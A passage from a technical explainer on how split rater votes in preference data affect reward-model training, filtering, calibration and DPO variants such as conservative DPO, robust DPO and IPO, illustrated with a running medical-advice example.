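| Unanimity | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

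The 60% share corresponds to a gap of 0.41. A stricter filter leaves fewer copies, but their labels are more one-sided, so the reward model learns a larger gap from them.

A third filter sets a minimum score difference. An AI judge or a person scores each response, and the developer drops pairs with similar scores. This can remove a lot of data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that roughly half the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with AI-generated ratings, differed by less than one point. Similar scores may only mean that both responses are equally good, not that the pair is contested. The filter can also keep contested pairs. If one judge gives the full medical answer a 5 and the referral a 3, the pair passes even if a panel would split over it.

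Developers can also discard items whose ratings vary widely. NVIDIA left samples with high disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release and filtered the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs discussed earlier in a similar way.

A fifth filter keeps a pair only if one or more trained reward models score the labeled winner higher. It needs no extra votes, so it works on datasets with a single label per pair. The pairs it removes are those whose labels conflict with the models' scores, which are not necessarily the pairs people disagree about.

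### Filtering with reward models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this last filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on the 26 million they kept. Their best eight-billion-parameter model outperformed all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels with the help of search engines and AI tools. AI judges then labeled more pairs after seeing similar human-verified examples. The researchers trained one reward model on the AI judges' labels and another only on the human-verified ones. In the second stage, they kept a pair if the model trained on human-verified labels agreed with the pair's original label and either the other model or the AI judges did too. They also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs instead of discarding them.

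To check the two-model filter, people judged samples of the kept pairs and the reversed pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the resulting label:

| Reward models used as the filter | Kept pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on AI judges' labels | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

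Most of the quality comes from the human-verified data. Adding the second new model improved agreement by only two and four points, and combining the two older models did no better than using the stronger one alone. Both older models score above 90% on RewardBench, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good filter.

Filtering improved the reward models. After eight rounds of the first stage, a model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 across the benchmarks. Filtering raised the average to 74.2 without human guidance and to 79.0 with it. Adding the rejected pairs back with reversed labels raised it further, to 83.0. Many of the rejected pairs had evidently been mislabeled, so discarding them would have wasted useful data.

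Reversing a label assumes that the pair has a right answer. Suppose each near-copy of the medical pair has one rater's label, so 60% of the labels favor A and 40% favor B. If both reward models slightly favor A, the filter keeps every A label and rejects every B label. All the remaining labels then favor A, and reversing the rejected ones adds more A labels. Checking human agreement might not reveal this problem. If people agreed with 95% of clear labels and 60% of contested ones, average agreement would still be 86% with about a quarter of the kept pairs contested.

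Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, tested a simpler version with DPO. They scored the responses in five public datasets with one reward model. In the four datasets that were not purely about code, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. They removed the pairs where it disagreed with the label and trained two language models on the rest. Despite the smaller datasets, the average score over 14 benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for every dataset and both models.

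These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, math and code, where a wrong label is usually an error rather than a sign of disagreement, so they provide little evidence about requests on which raters disagree over whether to comply. The reward-model filter alone was also not enough to build a good mixture of datasets. A mixture of all five filtered this way scored 51.7 with Llama and 57.8 with Qwen, below the 54.0 and 59.6 of unfiltered TuluDPO, the best single dataset. A mixture that also had to pass checks on prompt quality narrowly beat TuluDPO, with 54.2 and 60.5, and adding pairs to improve the balance of tasks raised the scores to 56.0 and 62.1.

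### What low-agreement pairs can still teach

An early study of summarization suggests that a reward model can learn something from disputed pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used pairs of Reddit post summaries that more than one person had compared. It drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from this data: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set that reflected the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. Because the sets were the same size, differences in the results reflect their composition, not the amount of data.

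The reward model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Relevance | Factual consistency | Fluency |
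|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

High-agreement pairs were best for teaching factual consistency, but the full range of agreement levels worked better for coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model that sees only such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. The lowest-agreement set did badly, so the results don't support keeping every disputed pair, but they suggest that a strict agreement filter can remove useful examples, at least for summaries.

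Pang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for policies in their study of small-margin pairs. They first confirmed the usual reason for filtering. When they trained a Llama model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of score difference, its AlpacaEval 2 results got worse as the difference shrank.

They attribute this to likelihood displacement. DPO's loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. The researchers suspect that small differences between similar responses make displacement more likely by producing unstable updates.

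Their alternative, MixDPO, has two stages:

1. Sort the pairs by score difference and train with DPO on those that differ by at least 0.5 points, starting with the largest differences.
2. Use supervised fine-tuning on the remaining pairs. This raises the probability of each successive word in the preferred response and ignores the rejected one.

The second stage can't lower the loss by making both responses less probable. With UltraFeedback, it covered 7,387 pairs. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 7.7% for Mistral. The researchers also tested stopping after the first stage, which discards the small-margin pairs. Including the second stage gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate, so the gain did not come only from sorting the data.

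The benefit was sensitive to the cut-off. Moving 18,653 pairs into the supervised stage reduced Llama's win rate to 6.5%, and moving 30,653 reduced it to 3.8%, well below its rate with ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Llama did worse with MixDPO than with ordinary DPO even at the best cut-off (26.3% against 31.2% on one of the two reported win rates).

A small difference between AI ratings also differs from a split vote, because it can mean that the two responses are about equally good, in which case training the policy to imitate either one is harmless. In the medical example, the supervised stage would teach the policy to give the full answer with no sign that two raters objected. Supervised training also tends to reproduce the frequencies in its data. A is the majority label on the near-copies 68% of the time, so the policy would learn to give a full answer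 about two times in three and a referral the rest of the time.

### The selection effect

Raters tend to disagree where the specification is unclear, so discarding contested items removes examples of those cases. The reward model still scores responses to borderline requests, but it has to generalize from other items to do so. Giving an evenly split pair a soft label of 0.5 pulls the reward gap toward 0, while discarding the pair leaves the gap unconstrained.

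Suppose a developer has 1,000 items, with 100 for each of ten provisions. Raters split on 200 of them. These are concentrated in two provisions, one on medical advice and one on information with both harmful and legitimate uses:

| Provision | Items | Contested | Left after a unanimity filter | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Information with harmful uses | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 2.5% |
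| Eight others combined | 800 | 40 | 760 | 80% | 95% |

The filter keeps 80% of the dataset but removes 80% of the items for the two provisions where the developer most needs guidance.

The surviving items can also point in a different direction from the discarded ones. Say that 16 of the 20 remaining medical items concern emergencies, where every rater wants a referral, and four concern vitamins, where every rater wants a direct answer. The 80 discarded items concern drug interactions, and on each of them raters voted three to two for a full answer. Consider again a crude reward model with a single score for including a referral:

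- With majority labels on all 100 items, 84 favor a full answer, and the best gap is 1.66 in its favor.
- With soft labels on all 100 items, the average share for a full answer is 52%, and the best gap is 0.08 in its favor.
- With only the 20 unanimous items, 16 favor a referral, and the best gap is 1.39 in favor of the referral.

For drug interactions, the filtered model predicts that 80% of raters want a referral, but only 40% do. A larger model could distinguish a drug question from an emergency, but it couldn't learn how raters treat drug-interaction questions because the filtered data contain none. With a different set of clear cases, the error could just as easily favor answering too freely.

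Collecting more unanimous medical items would restore the provision's share of the data without filling this gap, since the new items would also be easy. Djuhera and colleagues saw a related shift between tasks. Information-seeking prompts made up 38% or 49% of TuluDPO, depending on which of the study's two figures is right, but only 28.5% of the researchers' mixture after a first round of filters for prompt quality and reward. The model trained on this mixture was slightly worse at following instructions than the one trained on TuluDPO. The researchers then added 17,000 math and code pairs, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs under a looser quality standard. The model trained on the final mixture followed instructions better than the TuluDPO model.

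A developer can detect the problem by counting how many items survive for each provision. For provisions that lose many items, it makes sense to find out why raters disagreed before deleting anything. Discarding is easiest to justify when raters misread the task and nobody can relabel the item. It is also reasonable when an item lacks the information needed for a verdict, such as the name of the prescribed drug, but the policy will still need some way to respond when users ask such questions. If the provision is ambiguous or raters' values differ, the discarded items are a useful list of cases to settle in the specification. A developer can also keep the items and mask disputed responses during reinforcement learning.

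### Filtering test data

Filtering contested items out of the training data changes what the model learns, because it leaves the model without examples of those kinds of requests. If the developer applies the same filter to the test data, the model is unaffected, but the developer can't see how it handles the requests that were missing from its training.

Suppose a large panel has judged all 1,000 items, so that the majority preference is reliable, and the developer compares two reward models:

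| | 800 unanimous items | 200 contested items | All items | Medical provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 55% | 87% | 63% |
| Model 2 | 94% | 70% | 89% | 75% |

Model 1 is 95% accurate and scores higher than Model 2 when the test includes only the unanimous items. On the full test, Model 2 scores higher, and Model 1 gets more than a third of the medical items wrong.

A five-person panel can't reliably determine which response to a contested item is right, which is a reasonable argument for excluding these items from an accuracy score. If 60% of all raters would favor A on each item, a model that always picked A would appear wrong on 40% of the items where the panel splits three to two. It is better to report contested items separately and have a larger panel judge at least a sample of them. This requires keeping the original votes, which a developer can't recover from a dataset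 that someone else has filtered.

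## How each choice affects reward model calibration

A reward model's scores imply a probability that raters will prefer one response in a pair to the other, which a developer can check against what the raters chose. The result depends on whether the developer uses the majority label or the share of raters who chose each response. A model can closely match the majority labels and still be far from those shares.

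### Two measures and two references

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar predictions into bins, for example all those between 0.9 and 1. It takes the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome in each bin, then averages these differences, with more weight on larger bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − average outcome in bin b|

Here n is the number of items and n_b is the number in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each prediction q and its outcome y:

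Brier score = (1/n) × Σ_i (q_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. The outcome can be either the vote share or the majority label, which is 1 if the majority chose the response and 0 if not.

Suppose a large panel judges ten pairs like the medical one and splits 60/40 on each. One reward model predicts 0.95 for the majority's choice every time, and another predicts 0.6:

| Prediction | ECE, majority labels | Brier, majority labels | ECE, vote shares | Brier, vote shares |
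|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Measured against majority labels, the first model looks almost perfectly calibrated and the second looks badly underconfident. Measured against vote shares, the second is perfectly calibrated and the first is 35 points overconfident. The better reference depends on why the raters disagreed.

Vote shares from small panels add error. Halpern and colleagues prove that for squared error this amounts to a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Their proof is for sets of reward functions, but the same argument covers any predicted probability. On a pair with a true share of 0.6, five votes add 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048 on average, so even a perfect model would have about that Brier score. The constant doesn't change which of two models is better on average, but it makes a good model look worse than it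 is. To estimate it, a developer can multiply the two vote shares for each pair, divide by one less than the number of raters, and average the results. ECE is less affected, because random errors in the shares mostly cancel within a large bin.

But real errors can also cancel within a bin. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, illustrate this with weather forecasts. A model predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated although they are wrong for both kinds. Similarly, a reward model that predicts 0.8 on five unanimous pairs and five 3–2 pairs has an ECE of 0 against the vote shares, because the average share is also 0.8. Its Brier score is 0.04, since every prediction is off by 0.2. A developer who cares about contested items therefore needs the Brier score,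 or separate ECEs for clear and contested items.

Thies and colleagues also measured the ECE of existing reward models on the second version of RewardBench, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, and this link was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic. Because calibration was measured against the benchmark's answer rather than a set of votes, a low ECE on this test means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions with a settled answer. It is weak evidence of calibration on contested questions.

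### Recalibrating on majority labels

After training, developers can correct an overconfident model with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For a reward model, the prediction becomes sigmoid(g/T). A T above 1 pulls every prediction toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes predictions away from it. Developers usually pick the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labels.

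*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives too low a temperature when the held-out labels are majority labels. In the ten 60/40 pairs, for example, a prediction of 0.95 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94. Every majority label is A, so the loss keeps falling as T shrinks and the prediction approaches 1. With vote shares as the target, the loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.6, which means 2.94/T equals 0.405 and T is 7.3.

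A real held-out set also contains pairs on which the model confidently favors the wrong response. These raise the best T, because a confident mistake produces a large loss. The chosen T balances the effects of all the pairs, and contested pairs with majority labels lower it when they should raise it. Tao and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the model gives the majority's choice a higher probability than the true share of raters who prefer it. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10H, the best T was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. Both values reduce the model's confidence, but 2.03 doesn't reduce it enough.

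They also prove that the error grows with disagreement if the model is about equally confident on clear and contested items. A prediction of 0.95 is off by 0.15 when the vote share is 0.8, and by 0.35 when it is 0.6. The proof treats the model's confidence as close to 1. At a prediction of 0.95, the error can first fall from 0.05 to zero as the vote share drops from 1 to 0.95, before it rises. In all three experiments where they grouped items by disagreement, the error rose steadily as disagreement increased.

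A small constructed example with three clusters of data points shows both effects. Raters agree on the two outer clusters, but on the middle one 70% choose one label and 30% choose another, so the majority label there is always the same. Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, also with majority labels. ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against the rater distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. Two other standard corrections had almost the same result, and the remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster. A near-certain prediction is off by about 30 points on that cluster, which averages out to about 10 points overall if the cluster holds a third of the data, consistent with the measured 9.64%.

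On real data, majority labels harmed calibration less. The table shows ECE against the raters' votes for one image classifier and two language classifiers. The language classifiers were tested on ChaosNLI, which has 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels for whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Images (ResNet-50) | Sentences (RoBERTa-Large) | Sentences (DeBERTa-v3) |
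|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97% | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Temperature | Majority | 4.29% | 10.55% | 11.63% |
| Temperature | Smoothed majority | 1.57% | 4.16% | 2.65% |
| Temperature | One random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% | 3.20% |
| Temperature | Vote shares | 1.51% | 3.22% | 3.45% |
| Dirichlet | Majority | 4.46% | 11.55% | 12.69% |
| Dirichlet | Vote shares | 1.25% | 2.57% | 3.19% |

The choice of labels affected the error much more than the choice of method. Temperature scaling with majority labels improved all three models but left much more error than scaling with votes. The Dirichlet method adjusts and mixes the scores for all the classes, so it is far more flexible than a single temperature. This flexibility made the results slightly worse with majority labels, but with vote shares the method gave the lowest error in the table for two of the three models.

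One random vote per item worked about as well as the full vote shares, because the expected loss is the same. A developer who can afford only one rater for each held-out item can therefore calibrate against the distribution of votes, provided nobody has replaced the votes with majority labels. Developers who have only majority labels can smooth them. Tao and colleagues set the amount of smoothing from how much probability the model places, on average, outside the majority label, which reduced ECE by 9–77% across eight combinations of dataset and model.

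All these tests involve image or language classification, not reward models, and two of the four datasets used simulated diagnoses of skin conditions. The argument about T also applies to reward models because the loss is the same, but the size of the effect could differ.

Even the right temperature divides every reward gap by the same number, so it can't reduce only the gaps on contested pairs. In later reinforcement learning, dividing all rewards by T has the same effect as multiplying beta by T. A developer could fit a separate temperature for each provision, so that a divisive provision gets a stronger correction. Nobody seems to have tested this on reward models. In the closest comparison by Tao and colleagues, a separate temperature for each class did about as well as a single one.

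### Reward models trained on majority labels and on every vote

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence on reward models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with each rater's vote as a separate example. The second method is close to training on soft labels.

They then sorted held-out pairs by how the raters had voted. In high-agreement pairs, no rater rejected the majority's choice. In tied pairs, most raters called a tie. The strongly diverging pairs are the part of the diverging group in which raters had significant preferences for opposite responses. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, so the figures can't fall below 0.5:

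| Pairs | MultiPref: number | Majority labels | Every vote | HelpSteer2: number | Majority labels | Every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Tied | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 | 69 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All | 500 | 0.762 | 0.647 | 576 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

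With majority labels on MultiPref, the reward model was slightly more confident on diverging pairs than on pairs where raters agreed. Training on every vote lowered its confidence everywhere but left the two groups almost equal, at 0.663 and 0.669. Confidence was highest on the strongly diverging pairs, where it should be lowest. On HelpSteer2, the model was less confident on diverging pairs, as it should be, but the differences were small.

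Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in regression models trained to predict the helpfulness of each HelpSteer2 response on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models were trained on every rater's score, the predicted scores of the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 0.68 for high-agreement pairs, 0.34 for tied pairs and 0.69 for strongly diverging pairs. AI judges were no better at recognizing diverging pairs. A judge comparing MultiPref responses named a winner for 73.1% of the high-agreement pairs and 73.8% of the diverging ones.

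The researchers also tested whether they could identify the strongly diverging pairs from the models' outputs. For the Bradley-Terry and regression models, they treated a smaller difference in scores as a sign of conflict. For the mean-variance models, they compared the difference between the two means with the predicted standard deviations. For the classifier over rating levels, they used its measure of how divisive a response is.

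They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair looks more contested than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy in the table is the share of raters' preferences that match the model's choice:

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
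| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined scores | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, every score | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean-variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over rating levels | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Each test set has only about 70 strongly diverging pairs, so the standard error is roughly 0.04 and the single-score models are indistinguishable from chance. The mean-variance model trained with graded labels is clearly better than chance on MultiPref, but at 0.615 it would still rank a clear pair as more contested than a strongly diverging one almost two times in five. The mean-variance model trained only on winners was barely better than chance at predicting preferences on MultiPref.

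### Why training on every vote did not single out contested pairs

Training a model on every vote may not make its gaps much smaller on diverging pairs. The soft-label loss is lowest when the prediction equals the vote share, but the model can reach that minimum for a given pair only if it can set that pair's gap freely. On a new pair, it can rely only on patterns it has learned. If it can't distinguish contested pairs from clear ones, it minimizes the loss by predicting their average vote share for both.

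Zhang and colleagues' average results fit this explanation. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its choices an average probability of 76.2%, but only 66.3% of raters' preferences matched them. When the model was trained on every vote, the two figures were 64.7% and 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the difference shrank from about four points to one. The comparison is rough because ties may affect the two figures differently, but it suggests that training on every vote removed nearly all the average overconfidence.

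However, the correction was almost the same for every kind of pair. If we convert the average probabilities to reward gaps, the gaps on MultiPref shrank by about half for each kind, much as they would with a temperature of 2. On HelpSteer2 they shrank by between 15% and 26%. The result resembles the model that predicts 0.8 for both unanimous and 3–2 pairs, which is right on average but too low for unanimous pairs and too high for 3–2 pairs.

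Diverging pairs are also hard to represent with a single score. The Bradley-Terry models gave tied pairs the smallest score gaps, so they had learned to recognize responses of similar quality. But in a diverging pair, at least one rater had a significant preference, and the two responses usually differ in some obvious way, such as their length or whether one of them refuses. To predict a small gap, the model has to learn that this difference attracts some raters and puts others off, and that the two effects roughly cancel out for that request. MultiPref may be too small to teach that, and these experiments didn't test whether a larger dataset would produce better results.

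Zhang and colleagues reported confidence for whichever response scored higher, which makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose raters split evenly on a group of pairs, and the model predicts 0.35 for response A on half of them and 0.65 on the rest. The predictions average 0.5, which is correct, but the reported figure would be 0.65. Random errors therefore raise the figure. They can't explain the AUROC results, though, because that test depends only on whether contested pairs have smaller score gaps than clear ones.

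A mean-variance model handles these pairs better because it can predict that raters will disagree even when it predicts a large difference between the responses' means.

### Measured and inferred effects

Halpern and colleagues also measured squared error against vote shares. They found that sets of two to four reward functions had a lower error than the best possible single function, but they assumed that a single function assigns a probability of 1 to the response it prefers. On a 60/40 pair, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 0.6 has an error of 0. The result therefore doesn't show that a set of functions is better calibrated than one model trained on soft labels.

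The closest evidence on weighted labels is the comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues, in which weights produced larger errors than soft labels. That study measured errors against the strength of raters' preferences, not vote shares. The effect of filtering is also an inference, because the tests of filtered data described earlier measured accuracy, benchmark scores and correlations with expert ratings, none of which shows whether the predicted probabilities match the votes.

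In the table, "measured" means a study tested reward models against raters' votes. The first column of results compares the models' average confidence with the share of votes that went to the models' choices.

| Training labels | Average confidence | Ability to identify contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard majority labels | Measured: too high by about 10 points on MultiPref and 4 on HelpSteer2 | Measured: no better than chance |
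| Soft labels or every vote | Measured for every vote: within about 1 point on both datasets | Measured for every vote: no better than chance |
| Distributional, with graded labels or ratings | Inferred: close to the vote shares, because the loss uses every rater's label | Measured: modest, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Majority labels weighted by agreement | Inferred: too high, because the loss sets no finite target for the gap | Inferred: slightly better than hard labels if training is short |
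| Filtered by agreement | Inferred: too high, especially on contested pairs | Inferred: no better than hard labels, because few contested pairs remain in training |

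## Split votes in direct preference optimization

A developer who trains a reward model can check and correct its calibration before any policy learns from the model. DPO has no such stage because it trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, so how a dataset records a three-to-two vote directly affects what the policy learns to write.

### The policy's implicit reward gap

Let π(A) be the probability that the policy gives to response A, and π₀(A) the probability under the starting model. DPO measures how far training has moved the policy toward A and away from B:

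h = ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

DPO loss = −ln sigmoid(βh)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, derives this loss from the usual goal of maximizing reward minus beta times the KL divergence. The policy that achieves this goal has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, leaving r_A − r_B = βh. The earlier results on best reward gaps therefore apply to βh in DPO.

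With the vote share as the target, the best βh for the 3–2 pair is 0.405. If β is 0.1, h is about 4, so even a narrow majority can change the policy substantially.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO loses a safeguard by skipping the reward model. Suppose 80% of all raters prefer A to B, but only three judge the pair. All three will choose A 51% of the time. When they do, the gap that minimizes the loss is infinite, and the resulting policy never gives B, whatever the value of beta. A reward model has the same infinite target, but regularization keeps its scores finite in practice, so the KL penalty still restrains the policy. With DPO, a developer can still stop training early.

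Another remedy is to distill a separate reward model into the policy. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) does this by training the policy to match the difference between the rewards the model gives to two responses. The results were similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. For contested items, a developer could train a reward model on soft labels, check its calibration, and then distill it.

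Matching the vote share also doesn't prevent the likelihood displacement described earlier. *C2-DPO* derives the DPO loss from an optimization problem that limits divergence only on responses in the dataset. It proves that the best policy for that problem tends to make both the preferred and the rejected response less probable. In the medical example, the lost probability could go to a third answer that no rater judged.

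### Conservative DPO and soft labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing applied to DPO:

loss = −(1 − ε) ln sigmoid(βh) − ε ln sigmoid(−βh)

Here ε is the assumed chance that a label is wrong, and it is normally the same for every pair. A 3–2 majority label therefore gets the same best gap as a 5–0 one (2.20 if ε is 0.1), as with any uniform smoothing. If the developer instead sets ε for each pair to the share of raters who dissented, the formula becomes the soft-label loss.

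*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) uses a similar target for each pair, but computes it from a weighted average of graded labels instead of the raw vote share. It converts the labels to numbers, such as 0.9 for "A is clearly better" and 0.1 for "B is clearly better", ranks the raters by how close they are to the panel's consensus, and gives the most weight to those in the middle of the ranking. If three raters find A clearly better and two find B clearly better, the plain average is 0.58. The published weights give about 0.68, because the middle rater belongs to the majority. The target gap is then 0.74, nearly twice what the vote share implies.

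A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on MultiPref and tested on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement. In the table, closeness to 0.5 is 1 minus the average distance between the prediction and 0.5. AUROC again measures how well the predictions separate contested pairs from clear ones.

| Training | Accuracy, clear pairs | Closeness to 0.5, contested pairs | AUROC |
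|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO, majority labels | 79.5% | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| Conservative DPO, smoothing of 0.1 | 74.0% | 0.874 | 0.550 |
| IPO (described below), majority labels | 84.0% | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 | 0.812 |

FGD-Align did best on all three measures, but much of its ability to separate the pairs didn't come from the labels, because the untrained model already separated them fairly well. There was also no comparison with raw vote shares. A second dataset, labeled by four AI models, helps isolate the effect of the soft target. AUROC on it was 0.541 with majority labels, 0.600 with hard labels from the new aggregation method, and 0.649 with soft labels from the same method. A little under half of the gain over majority labels came from the soft target.

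### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, also assume that random errors reverse a share ε of the labels, but their loss corrects for those errors:

loss = [−(1 − ε) ln sigmoid(βh) + ε ln sigmoid(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss differs from conservative DPO only in its scaling and the sign of the second term. Suppose A is truly better and ε is 0.1, so nine rows in ten are labeled A and one is labeled B. On average, the loss for preferring A has a weight of (0.81 − 0.01)/0.8 = 1, and the loss for preferring B has a weight of (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0, so the expected loss is the ordinary DPO loss on the clean label.

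The next table shows how strongly one row naming A pushes the gap upward when ε is 0.1. A negative value means the row pushes the gap back down.

| Current gap | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

The robust push never falls below 0.125, so a single row has no best gap and its loss has no lower limit. The method relies on rows with the opposite label to push back. If the dataset has one row per vote, the best prediction is (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) with robust DPO and p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε with conservative DPO. For the 3–2 pair, this gives:

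| Assumed error rate ε | Conservative prediction | Gap | Robust prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 1.00 | Infinite |

Conservative DPO keeps the uncertainty in the training target, while robust DPO corrects for it to recover the label that error-free raters would have given. If the two votes for B were mistakes, robust DPO is right, and conservative DPO makes the policy's preference for A weaker than it should be. If those two raters really want a referral to a doctor, there is no single correct label to recover. Robust DPO with an ε of 0.4 would then treat their votes as noise and train the policy as if everyone had chosen A.

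Many datasets contain both kinds of disagreement. If 62.5% of raters favor A and each rater votes for the wrong response by mistake 10% of the time, 60% of the votes will go to A. Robust DPO with an ε of 0.1 then recovers the 62.5%. So the method can handle a split over values, as long as ε covers only errors. A developer could estimate the error rate from trusted items with undisputed answers.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation instead. If the validation labels are majority votes, cross-validation could select too high a value, because those labels favor confident predictions on contested pairs. A single ε also can't fit provisions with different error rates, and it doesn't help when most raters share the same misreading. RE-PO, described earlier, estimates each rater's reliability separately, but it can discount raters who consistently dissent.

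The main experiment was an ideal case for robust DPO. The task was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, then reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO on the clean labels also reached 0.99. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, robust DPO with an ε of 0.1 improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. Neither test separated labeling errors from differences in values.

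The correction also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is about 1.6 times as many when ε is 0.1 and 25 times as many when ε is 0.4.

### IPO and geometric averaging

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to prevent infinite gaps, replaces the log loss with a squared error:

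loss = (βh − ½)²

In IPO, a row that labels A as preferred has a target gap of 0.5, and a row that labels B as preferred has a target of −0.5. With one row per vote, the best gap is the average of these targets, p − ½, where p is the share of votes for A. This is 0.1 for a 3–2 vote and 0.5 for a 5–0 vote. With majority labels, both pairs get 0.5, so IPO limits the gap but reflects the split only if the developer keeps the individual votes.

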